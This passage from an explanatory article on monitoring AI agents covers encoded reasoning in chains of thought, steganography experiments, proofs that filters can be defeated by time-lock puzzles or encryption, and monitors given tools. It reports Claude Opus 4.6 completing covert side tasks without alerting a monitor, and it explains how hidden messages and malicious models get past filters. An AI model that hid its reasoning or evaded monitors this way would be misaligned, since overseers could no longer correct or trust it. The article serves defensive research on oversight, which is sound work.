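- If the second copy did worse, the cause might be an unfamiliar style that the base model found hard to imitate.

Paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still working would be more direct, since it would remove any hidden code before the model could use it. But Roger found that this interferes with the model's work. Even without paraphrasing, asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks reduced accuracy by 7%.

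In a discussion of the results, Roger estimated how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed. He thought the paraphrases must have destroyed at least a fifth of any code based on wording or layout. In that case, the code would contribute at most five times the difference between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. He called this a rough sketch, because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of those 50 points. He also said a difference of about 5 points in a future model would worry him a lot. By the same arithmetic, up to 25 points could then come from a code.

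Anthropic repeated the test a year later with 11,000 maths transcripts and a paraphraser that copied less of the original. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 again reports very similar scores for the two copies, this time on the AIME 2025 maths competition. The transcripts contained no tool use, so the result doesn't cover an agent that can call a program to do its encoding.

### Can a paraphrase remove a code?

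Anwar and colleagues used their six planted codes to check the assumption behind Anthropic's test. Two codes were in the formatting of the loan summaries, two in the wording and two in the meaning, such as how favourably a summary presented the same facts. The table shows how often a model that knew the code still predicted the decision correctly after a mild paraphrase based on Roger's instructions and after a more aggressive one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

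| Location of the code | No paraphrase | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild paraphrase fully removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive one worked much better against codes based on formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. In one case it changed annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the number, a twelvefold error. Neither paraphrase removed the codes based on meaning, and no good paraphrase could, because it has to preserve the meaning.

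Both possible results of Anthropic's test are therefore ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrase. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning itself.

This criticism of the method is fair, but it applies less strongly to the results for Claude. The team trained its models to use clear, deliberate codes, and a code a model developed by itself would probably be messier and easier to disrupt. A loan summary can also be slanted in more ways than the solution to an equation. Roger had already said that codes based on meaning worried him more than the ones he tested for, though he guessed that current models had few of either. It is still reasonable to conclude that Claude's maths didn't depend on anything the paraphrases removed.

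### How often do models succeed?

Other researchers have measured what models can do when asked to hide a message. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested whether models could reason in encoded text. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of the results, models could do this with simple codes but did worse as the text became more complex.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual success rate can be misleading. Most studies have one model hide a message and another try to read it, then count how often the message is recovered. This count doesn't show whether the writer or the reader failed. The team collected 7,200 texts from three small models, which had each followed six encoding rules, and used a fixed program to check what the texts contained. In 168 cases the message was there and the reader missed it.

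Two of the rules specified where each letter of the message had to appear. The first two rows of the table show how many of 400 texts followed such a rule completely. The last row shows how many messages each model could read in the same 158 texts, which used a less direct pattern.

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote by the simpler rule (of 400) | 374 | 221 | 210 |
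| Wrote by the stricter rule (of 400) | 338 | 262 | 17 |
| Read the message (of 158) | 157 | 1 | 19 |

337 of GPT-5.4-mini's texts were too short for the message, so its result of 17 does not necessarily show a severe inability. Gemini's result of 157 may be partly due to familiarity, since it had written 153 of the texts itself. All three models could read messages in standard computer encodings almost perfectly when the encoded string was not hidden.

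A success can also be misleading. The team edited some of Gemini's texts so that the hidden message changed by one character. Gemini still reported the old message in 44 of 58 cases and gave the new one in only four. When the team replaced the whole message, Gemini read the new one correctly in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently reading the text, but it probably also corrected the one-character changes because they looked like spelling mistakes.

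Gemini also hid messages in patterns that its instructions hadn't specified. The researchers found such patterns in 28% of its texts, compared with 1% or less for the other two models. They added some of their checks only after looking at the texts, so they may have missed other patterns. An auditor who searches for a list of known codes may likewise miss codes that aren't on it.

A shared convention greatly increases the number of hidden messages a model can read. On 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 at first read 5 messages and GPT-5.4-mini read 16. After the team explained how to extract the hidden symbols, Claude read 57 and GPT-5.4-mini read 30. A company that tested Claude as a sentinel with the first set of instructions would badly underestimate what Claude could extract, and so overestimate the steganographic gap.

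A model trying to avoid notice also does better when it can reason in private. In tests of covert side tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without alerting a weaker monitor in 18% of runs when the monitor could read all its reasoning, and in 46% when the model also had a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Anthropic considers the second setting less realistic and treats its result as a rough upper limit. These runs measure concealment in general, and the model could succeed without using a secret code.

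Leaving something out of a chain of thought is probably easier than encoding it, and models have become much better at it. The frontier models in OpenAI's March study of controllability followed instructions about their reasoning at most 15.4% of the time. By June, AISI had measured 30% for Claude Opus 4.8, 64% for Claude Mythos 5 and 78% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. AISI used only some of the original benchmarks and let the models reason at maximum effort. It also tuned its prompts, which raised the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 considerably. Some of the March scores may therefore have been low because the prompts didn't bring out what the models could do.

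Still, none of the same models was especially reliable at keeping a secret over a long conversation. Anthropic tested this by giving them a password, telling them never to mention it even in their reasoning, and having another model question them.

### Strange words in real reasoning

The cases above all involve codes that researchers planted or asked for. The nearest thing to evidence of hidden content in ordinary reasoning is odd language. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published chains of thought from OpenAI's o3 that are worded so unusually that they are hard to follow. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an example and say it is unclear whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

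There are several harmless explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole chain of thought when the final answer is right, so a phrase that contributed nothing can become a habit because it often appeared in successful attempts. Models also sometimes switch languages while reasoning, which Roger regards as a quirk of style. And a model that solves thousands of similar problems may develop a shorthand, as human specialists do. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

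Comparing two readers could help separate these cases. If the odd words are leftovers from training, the model should do just as well without them. If they are shorthand, deleting them should make the model do worse, but a capable sentinel should be able to learn them from a glossary or enough examples. The odd words would be more worrying if they helped the model and no sentinel could learn to use them.

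Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos 5's jargon is not that kind of problem. On OpenAI's test problems that have only a few known solution routes, a judge model found one of those routes in Mythos 5's reasoning about as often as it did in the reasoning of other recent Claude models. On these problems, at least, another model could still follow the argument despite the denser language.

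## What has been proved about the limits of monitors?

Unlike an experiment, a theorem can cover every monitor of a given kind, including ones nobody has built. The best-known such theorems come from a team that includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient outside filter can pick out harmful prompts or outputs.

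A filter is a simple monitor that reads a text and either passes or blocks it. A prompt filter reads what a user sends to a model, and an output filter reads what the model sends back. For an agent, the prompt could be a file it receives and the output a file it saves. The developer may train the filter on the untrusted model's answers to test prompts, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. It must also pass nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

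The team's main result assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) give one reason in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch. If the filter could do everything the model does, a company could use the filter instead of the untrusted model. Speed and cost are further reasons, as they are for other monitors.

### A lock that opens only after enough work

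The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. In the original version, the solver squares a number, divides the result by a fixed large number, and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on the remainder many times. The last remainder is the key to the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The puzzle's creator made the fixed number by multiplying two secret primes, which give a shortcut to the last remainder.

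A computer that does a million squarings a second needs ten minutes to solve a puzzle that takes 600 million. If the fixed number is 2,000 binary digits long, the setter needs only about 4,000 multiplications, which take a few thousandths of a second. A monitor with two seconds to decide can complete a third of one percent of the squarings. By contrast, a company that wants to find a hashed parcel number can divide the four trillion candidates among a thousand machines and finish a thousand times sooner.

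Nobody has proved that the squaring puzzle has no faster solution; the assumption rests on decades of experience. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle, but newer ones use problems that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. The team's 2025 proof worked only with squaring. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026), states the result for time-lock puzzles in general, provided one-way functions exist.

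### Why a fast filter fails

People can phrase innocent requests in a great many ways, and a language model that imitates them uses random numbers to choose its words. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random digits, then use those digits in place of the random numbers to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model in the theorem can recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request.

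The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and the proof shows that it can't even detect that there is one. If a fast filter could tell these prompts from innocent ones, anyone could use it to tell the puzzle from random digits, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure. So a filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts will block only about 1% of the harmful ones.

The altered model also answers almost all innocent prompts exactly as the original did, so a company that tested it on ordinary requests would probably see no difference.

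The theorem covers filters that are "much faster" in the sense that they take fewer than about t^ε steps in a row, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some fixed number below 1. If ε were 0.5, filters that take fewer than about 24,000 steps in a row couldn't solve a puzzle that takes 600 million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that can take half as many steps as the model. It also doesn't depend directly on the filter's size. A small model that can run a program for ten minutes could solve the puzzle, while a large one that has to answer with a single token, like the first pass in Claude Code, could not.

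The theorem also requires innocent prompts to vary enough that a prompt can encode a puzzle. If the parcel company's staff could choose only from twenty fixed requests, each prompt could carry about 4.3 bits, which is far too few.

### When the user and the model share a key

The time-lock theorem holds even if the user and the model share no secret. If they do share one, the same argument defeats much stronger filters. The user encrypts the harmful request instead of locking it in a puzzle, and no polynomial-time filter can tell the resulting prompt from an innocent one, even if the filter runs far longer than the model. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, which ordinary encryption already assumes. For a single message, even that assumption is unnecessary, because a key as long as the message gives Shannon's perfect secrecy.

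In another version, the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages only the model can decrypt. The filter has this key too but still fails, as long as public-key encryption is secure. Both results assume that the model actively helps malicious users, which Ball and colleagues accept may be uncommon today.

A filter might instead rewrite each prompt to destroy whatever is hidden in it. The paper proves that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, a harmful prompt can be made to survive it too. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so heavier rewriting might still work. But heavy rewriting can also damage the content, as the experiments with loan summaries showed.

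### When harm is hard to recognise

An output filter has more information, since it sees both the prompt and the answer. If the harm in an answer is easy to recognise, the filter is easy to build. Ball and colleagues therefore consider answers whose harm is hard to judge in advance, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

Harm is represented by a harmfulness oracle, a function that scores every output and gives harmless ones zero. Neither the model nor the filter can query the oracle while running, although both may have learned from scored examples in training. The oracle stands for the outside world, where a plan's effects eventually appear. It isn't a program, so it has no limit on computing time.

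The theorem shows that for any model M, there is another model M′, about as fast as M, and an oracle that counts the outputs of M′ as harmful, although no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M. In the proof, M′ hides a locked message in an ordinary-looking answer. The oracle unlocks the message and uses it to score the answer.

M′ only has to create the puzzle, so it can use one that it could never solve. The result therefore holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For example, let λ set the size of the puzzle. At λ = 100, a model whose running time grows as λ³ takes a million steps, while a puzzle whose solving time grows as 2^λ takes about 10^30 steps to solve. A filter that runs a million times longer than the model takes 10^12 steps, which is still far too few to solve the puzzle.

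The table summarises the four theorems, with the numbers they have in the 2025 version.

| Theorem | Filter's computing power | Assumptions | The filter can't pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles | Harmful prompts |
| 2 | Any polynomial time | One-way functions, and a secret key shared by user and model | Harmful prompts |
| 3 | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption, and a model with a public key | Harmful prompts |
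| 4 | Any polynomial time, even more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles, and an oracle the filter can't consult | Harmful outputs |

Theorem 4 depends heavily on the oracle, which is chosen in the proof along with the model. An output is harmful because of the message the oracle finds in it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that filters must miss a familiar kind of harm, such as discrimination against clients.

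Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe M′ and the oracle in the proof as communicating through a covert channel that the filter can't detect. They point out that this requires a problem that is hard for the filter but not for the oracle. M′ also doesn't meet their definition of a complete system, which must give correct, useful and harmless answers when nobody is attacking it. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but a company often adds a filter because it doesn't know whether its model meets that definition.

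The theorem is easier to apply if we replace the oracle with a real recipient. If the recipient can spend a week opening the lock, the puzzle can take no longer than a week, so a filter that could also spend a week on it would succeed. Ball and colleagues therefore conclude that output filters fail when they have less computing power than whoever uses the output. They contrast their result, in which the recipient needs only enough time, with an earlier one by Glukhov and colleagues, in which the recipient needs a secret key.

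### One bad model is enough

These theorems prove that models of this kind exist, but not how common they are. As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, for every honest pair of prompt generator and model there is a malicious pair that gets past the filter. The malicious model is a new one built around the original, so the result doesn't show that a model already in use is vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore goes beyond what the team proved about any particular system.

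The malicious model is also strange. It searches every prompt for a puzzle, spends a long time solving it, and obeys whatever it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this may look contrived, but they cite an example from the history of cryptography. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in a program on the Ethereum blockchain. People had once regarded that type of flaw as a theoretical edge case. The example shows that weaknesses that seem contrived can be exploited in practice, but not how often this happens, since nobody tracks the ones that are never exploited.

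The 2026 version gives a better reply. An outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the models needs the filter to work for all of them, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. This is a good argument against a regulator certifying one filter for every company's models. It matters less to a parcel company with one known model, which needs to find out whether that model behaves like the one in the proof.

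Quanta Magazine reports that, in a follow-up study inspired by the theorems, researchers got past the filters of several commercial chatbots. So the difference in computing power between filter and model is a practical weakness in at least some systems, though this doesn't show that those models have the hidden behaviour described in the proof.

The theorems don't cover filters that can see inside the model. Such a filter might notice that a model was solving puzzles, but even full access to the weights doesn't guarantee that it would. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* points to a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the behaviour of certain kinds of model.

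### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the plans of riskier agents. If the Scientist AI is weaker than the agent, the theorems imply that it can't reliably block every harmful prompt. If it is equally capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

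The second half of this argument assumes that a system able to judge an agent's work could also do the work with similar resources, which isn't always true. An equally capable checker also raises the problem of whether anyone can trust it.

The 2026 version restates the conclusion as a requirement that the resources invested in safety match or exceed those invested in capability. The theorems don't quite prove this. Theorem 1 concerns the number of steps a filter can take in a row before it decides, not a company's budget. And matching the model's resources wouldn't be enough in the worst case, because Theorem 4 shows that even filters that run for longer than the model can fail. The theorems do show that a company can't get a guarantee for every possible model from a filter that is much weaker than the model and can't see inside it.

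Ball and colleagues go further and write that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to carry it out in the world. This is true of the oracle in their proof because they designed it that way. With the depot report, though, a statistician could find the faulty weather correction before anyone acted on it.

Villa and colleagues are more optimistic about separating the job of proposing answers from the job of filtering them. They prove that if a different component does each job, and each is secure at its own, the combined system is secure. Their proof assumes that a secure filter already exists, so it doesn't contradict the filtering theorems. They also accept that such a filter may have to be about as complex as the component it checks.

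### Limits that apply to any amount of computing

Some rules are impossible to enforce perfectly, even with unlimited computing power. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any text and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every allowed one. They prove that such a guard exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out in finite time whether an output breaks the rule.

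An algorithm can check any output for banned phrases, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete the customer database. A ban on programs that would do so is therefore called undecidable. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any guard for an undecidable rule misjudges infinitely many outputs, and if it never passes a forbidden one, it must block infinitely many harmless ones.

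Those mistakes could still be very rare. Some finite list of texts covers 99.9% of what a model will produce. A guard that stored the correct verdict for every text on the list and blocked everything else would miss nothing harmful and wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. There is no general method for finding the correct verdicts, but the example shows why the theorem sets no minimum for the average error.

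A guard's low average error is less reassuring if attackers can search for its mistakes. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however accurate the guard is on ordinary requests.

A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule perfectly if it watches a program run instead of reading the program in advance. If it sees every action and can stop each one, it can enforce the ban on deleting the database by blocking that command. It can't always enforce a ban on handing over text that breaks an undecidable rule, because it would have to decide whether the text breaks the rule before letting it through.

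A time limit makes many undecidable questions decidable, but not necessarily quick to answer. A gatekeeper can find out what a program does in an hour by running it for an hour. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no gatekeeper can always be right in less time. For any faster gatekeeper, there is a short program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Unlike the filtering theorems, this one needs no cryptographic assumption, but its program is as contrived as the model in those theorems.

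### When one record isn't enough

Hidden content can also escape a monitor that sorts outputs too coarsely. Suppose the monitor only classifies reports as ordinary or odd, and 5% are normally odd. If it judges one report at a time, it can't detect a code that keeps the proportion at 5%. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) generalises this result and gives two remedies. The monitor can make finer distinctions, or it can use an additional source of information that the agent doesn't control.

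Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of auditing tasks, some hidden message produces no steganographic gap on any of them. Such a message must be irrelevant to every task in the set.

Sometimes a single record doesn't contain the evidence at all. Suppose an assistant serves many customers, and a monitor has to decide whether the address in a reply belongs to the right customer or leaked from someone else's file. If leaks and innocent replies are equally common, a monitor that reads one reply can be right at most this often:

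1/2 + TV/2

TV is the total variation distance between innocent replies and leaks, which also limited the warden in the weather example. If leaked addresses look exactly like correct ones, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) compared nine language models with this limit, using 40 kinds of personal information. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. TV was 1 there, and a 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. The models averaged 60.9%, and the more capable ones were not clearly better. In another test, instructing the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of their shortfall therefore came from missing instructions about what to check.

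Instructions didn't help when TV was 0, because the reply contained nothing for the monitors to find. Xu then repeated the request after changing the other customers' data, and gave the monitors both replies and a rule for comparing them. The monitors were right 90% of the time. When Xu told models to imagine the second run instead, they scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

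## Does giving the monitor the same tools restore oversight?

One obvious remedy for the capability gap is to give the monitor every tool the agent has. With a code interpreter, the monitor could carry out the kind of second run that Xu's models had to reason about hypothetically. How much this helps depends on what the agent did to its data.

### Back to the depot report

A monitor with an interpreter can decompress the compressed copy and read it, and a more intelligent agent can't make gzip harder to undo. To confirm that the copy matches the original report in the log, the monitor should compare the decompressed text with the original. Compressing the original again and comparing the two files is unreliable, because a gzip file normally stores a timestamp and files made from the same text can therefore differ.

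The hash requires searching through candidates. If b bits are unknown, there are 2^b candidates, so each further bit doubles the work. The table assumes that each computer tries a million candidates a second.

| What the monitor has to find | Unknown bits | One computer | A thousand computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 400 depots | 8.6 | 0.4 milliseconds | Less than a microsecond |
| A random 30-bit number | 30 | 18 minutes | 1 second |
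| A depot and a ten-digit parcel number | 42 | 46 days | 67 minutes |
| A random 60-bit number | 60 | 36,500 years | 36.5 years |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 4 × 10^63 years | 4 × 10^60 years |

These are the times for a full search, and on average the match turns up halfway through. Searching a thousand times faster covers only about ten more bits in the same time. A single graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so a thousand cards would finish the 60-bit search in about two weeks. That might be worth doing in an investigation after an incident. A monitor that has two seconds on one ordinary computer can search only about 21 bits.

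An interpreter doesn't help the monitor read the encrypted copy, as the last row shows. If the agent encrypted the file with the company's public key, only the company can decrypt it. Once the agent has deleted the plain text, it can't read its own file, and neither could a monitor that was an exact copy of the agent with identical tools.

Tools also help a little with the faulty weather correction, because the monitor can recalculate the ranking without it. If the same depot still comes last, the mistake hardly matters to the company's question. If a different depot comes last, the answer depends on the correction, and the monitor still has to judge whether the correction is sound.

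Access to decoded content matters beyond single files. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested several cooperating agents and found that a monitor that saw the decoded content caught harm that other monitors missed.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has used a monitor with tools daily since 2025. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, that the company trained to review changes to software. Most earlier automatic reviewers received only the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. Reading a diff is quick, but it may not reveal that other code depends on a function the change deletes.

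The team compared GPT-5 given only the diff with GPT-5 given the whole repository (all of a project's files) and the ability to run code. Experienced engineers rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important faults but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and code execution, it caught more of the critical faults and raised fewer false alarms, improving both its recall (detection rate) and its precision (the share of its comments that were correct). Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

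The comparison gave the monitor both extra evidence (the repository) and an extra tool (the ability to run code), so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The equivalent in the depot example would be giving the monitor the log and the interpreter together.

The engineers' ratings are also uncertain. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment from the reviewer, then investigated for an hour and found it was right. Some comments counted as false alarms in the comparison may therefore have identified real faults.

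By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, each a proposed change that someone has to approve before it becomes part of the software. It also checks every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive.

These figures show that developers find the reviewer useful, but they don't give its recall, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer may be worse at judging Codex's work, or people may take less trouble over code they didn't write.

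OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It wants comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes, and a real fault would waste ten hours. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 7% chance of being right. If the fault would waste only one hour, the chance has to be above 50%.

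The same formula justifies flagging a possible deletion of the customer database even when the probability is tiny. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a reviewer set up for ordinary bugs to catch rare, serious harm. OpenAI separates similar jobs. When it trains models to write code, it uses checks that may be over-sensitive and can draw on extra information about the task.

### Judges that look for themselves

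Several studies in 2026 tested judges that can gather evidence before reaching a verdict. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 516 records of agents working on 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software. Judges had to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Some could only read the record, while others could also search the web or inspect a reconstruction of the files, database or screen as the agent had left them.

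The team scored judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), on a scale of 0 to 100. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. A cheaper model with tools could therefore match a much stronger one without them, which would help a company that trusts only its weaker models.

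However, F1 makes these judges look better than they are. If half the agents succeeded, a judge that always answered "success" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67. Both models averaged below 67 without tools, and DeepSeek with tools scored only about ten points above it.

The benefit also varied widely by task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentation slides and less than 2 on one set of database tasks. DeepSeek did better when allowed more rounds of tool use. Increasing reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. This suggests that the judges were limited more by missing evidence than by too little reasoning.

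*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It compared such judges with ordinary reasoning models on tests where the judge picks the better of two fixed answers, and found that they had no consistent advantage. On JudgeBench, one of these tests, the best judge with active checks scored 66.7% and the best ordinary model scored 67.7%. These tests mostly give the judge the information it needs, so there is less for it to find with tools.

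The monitor's tools also have to give it access to the right evidence. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an AI judge that could call up extra screenshots still saw only a small part of a terminal's contents. A conventional program that read the application's exact state could tell a near miss from a success.

Those studies tested whether agents had completed their tasks, while *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested whether agents had done harm. It used the same model as a judge with three kinds of access. The record-only judge read the instruction, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state-only judge did not see that record but had read-only access to the files, databases and accounts the agent left behind. The combined judge had both kinds of access.

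In one example of the difference, an agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The record looks routine, but only someone who opens the membership list would see that the group includes an address outside the company.

Of the 127 real harms in the tests, 66 were caught by both the record-only and state-only judges. The state-only judge alone caught another 33, the record-only judge alone caught 10, and neither caught the remaining 18. A company that acted on an alarm from either judge would have caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% if it had relied on the record-only judge.

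The state-only judge's failures show why a monitor with tools still needs records. In one case, the agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another, the harm had not yet happened when the judge checked. Some agents had followed an instruction they should have refused, but without changing the state.

The combined judge had all the evidence, but it caught fewer harms than the two separate judges together. On one set of 150 sessions, it caught 69% of the harms, compared with 77% for the separate judges. On the other two sets, it was behind by only one or two cases. In the 150-session set, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls, while the state-only judge made 24.1 with the same budget. A judge that has read an account of what happened seems to investigate less, which fits the earlier finding that more context can make a monitor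 worse. A company can avoid this by having one judge inspect the files before another reads the record.

False alarms are a more serious obstacle. In 86 harmless sessions, the record-only judge raised 6 false alarms and the state-only judge raised 14. Acting on an alarm from either judge would have meant false alarms in 15 sessions, or 17%. At that rate, a million harmless sessions would produce about 170,000 false alarms. Some of the 15 may have been justified, because people had labelled the sessions from the record alone. Setia and colleagues don't recommend the state-only judge for live monitoring. They suggest running it once over a set of test tasks to discover kinds of harm that the existing checks miss, then writing fixed checks for them that take little compute.

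Better evidence doesn't fix poor judgement either. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) gave weak monitors the output of conventional program-analysis tools. Most of them detected more, but they still often noticed harmful behaviour and then excused it or rated it too low.

### More time to think

When the evidence is already in the text, a monitor may need more thinking time instead of another tool. In their coin-flip puzzles with the code words "Sun" and "Moon", Anwar and colleagues repeatedly added "Wait" to the sentinel's reasoning so that it kept thinking until it had used a set number of tokens. They tried this with models of 14 billion and 3 billion parameters.

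The steganographic gap shrank as the token budget grew. To check that the sentinel was really decoding the text, the team had another model read the sentinel's reasoning and record how often it worked out what the two code words meant. The sentinel did this more often with a larger budget.

This code was probably easy to break because the sentinel can test its guesses against the puzzle. If it supposes that "Sun" means heads, it can follow the flips and see whether the story makes sense. Once it suspects that the words stand for the two sides of a coin, there are also only two ways to assign them. Thinking for longer wouldn't help it find a 256-bit key, because a nearly correct key gives no hint that it is close.

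The team also trained a small model to rewrite reasoning that used four code words so that the sentinel could read it. They rewarded the model when the gap shrank and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. This nearly closed the gap, mainly because the sentinel could use more of the reasoning, not because the receiver could use less. A paraphraser without the reward for closing the gap did not. But the training required questions with known answers and a receiver that could already read the code, so a company could use this method only if it already suspected a code and had a model that could read it.

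### What the tools cost

A monitor that investigates is slower and more expensive than one that only reads. In tests by Setia et al., the state-only judge took about two and a half minutes and cost 3.6 cents per session with DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1, it took a minute and a half and cost 51 cents. A monitor that investigated for two and a half minutes before each of 100 actions would add more than four hours to the task. You et al. note that delays build up when each check depends on the previous result, because the monitor can't run the checks at the same time.

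As with any expensive second monitor, a company can save money by running the monitor with tools only on what a cheap first monitor flags. In the depot example, it could at least send every file the first monitor can't read to a monitor with an interpreter.

Running the agent's code is also dangerous. If the agent's script sent an email to 400 depot managers, a careless replay would send it again. The monitor therefore needs a sandbox, which is an isolated environment with a copy of the data, no passwords, no outside connection, and limits on time, memory and disk space. Even unpacking a file requires a limit, because gzip can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte file may expand to 10 gigabytes.

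The sandbox in turn makes replay less faithful. A script that needs the internet will fail there or behave differently, so the monitor may not find out what the script did the first time. Keys pose a similar trade-off, because a monitor that held every key in the company would be an attractive target for thieves. The company could instead have a separate service decrypt one file at a time and record each request.

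Tools also expose the monitor to more misleading text. When it unpacks the depot report, it may read passages that the agent copied from a stranger's web page. A model can mistake such a passage for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. You et al. list prompt injection among the main risks of judges with tools, along with misuse of the tools and unintended side effects. They recommend limited permissions, clear rules for when to stop, and a way to pass difficult cases to people.

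The wording of a record can mislead a monitor even when it contains no instruction to the monitor. In a small test by Setia and colleagues, the record-only judge tended to miss more harm when the record made the same actions look authorised, while the state-only judge caught every case.

Some tools reduce this risk because their output is too limited to contain a persuasive argument. A program that compares two hashes returns only "match" or "no match", and one that counts database rows returns a number. Such tools can check whether the report named the right depot, but the monitor has to read the report's explanation to judge it.

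### If the monitor is as capable as the agent

A company might respond to errors of judgement by choosing a monitor as capable as the agent. Ball and colleagues pose a dilemma for this approach: a company that doesn't trust the agent needs some reason to trust an equally capable monitor, and if it has one, it could give the monitor the agent's job.

The usual reply is that checking is a narrower job than acting. The parcel company's agent may need to send emails, change schedules and pay invoices, while its monitor only needs to read files, run copies of programs in a sandbox and return a verdict. A monitor with harmful goals can approve something it should have blocked or block something harmless, but it can't empty a bank account by itself. The company can also test the monitor more easily than the agent, by planting faults in old reports and counting how many the monitor finds.

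Checking may take less computation too. OpenAI ran its reviewer with different token budgets on faults that people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults even with a small fraction of the tokens the coding model had used. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted tests.

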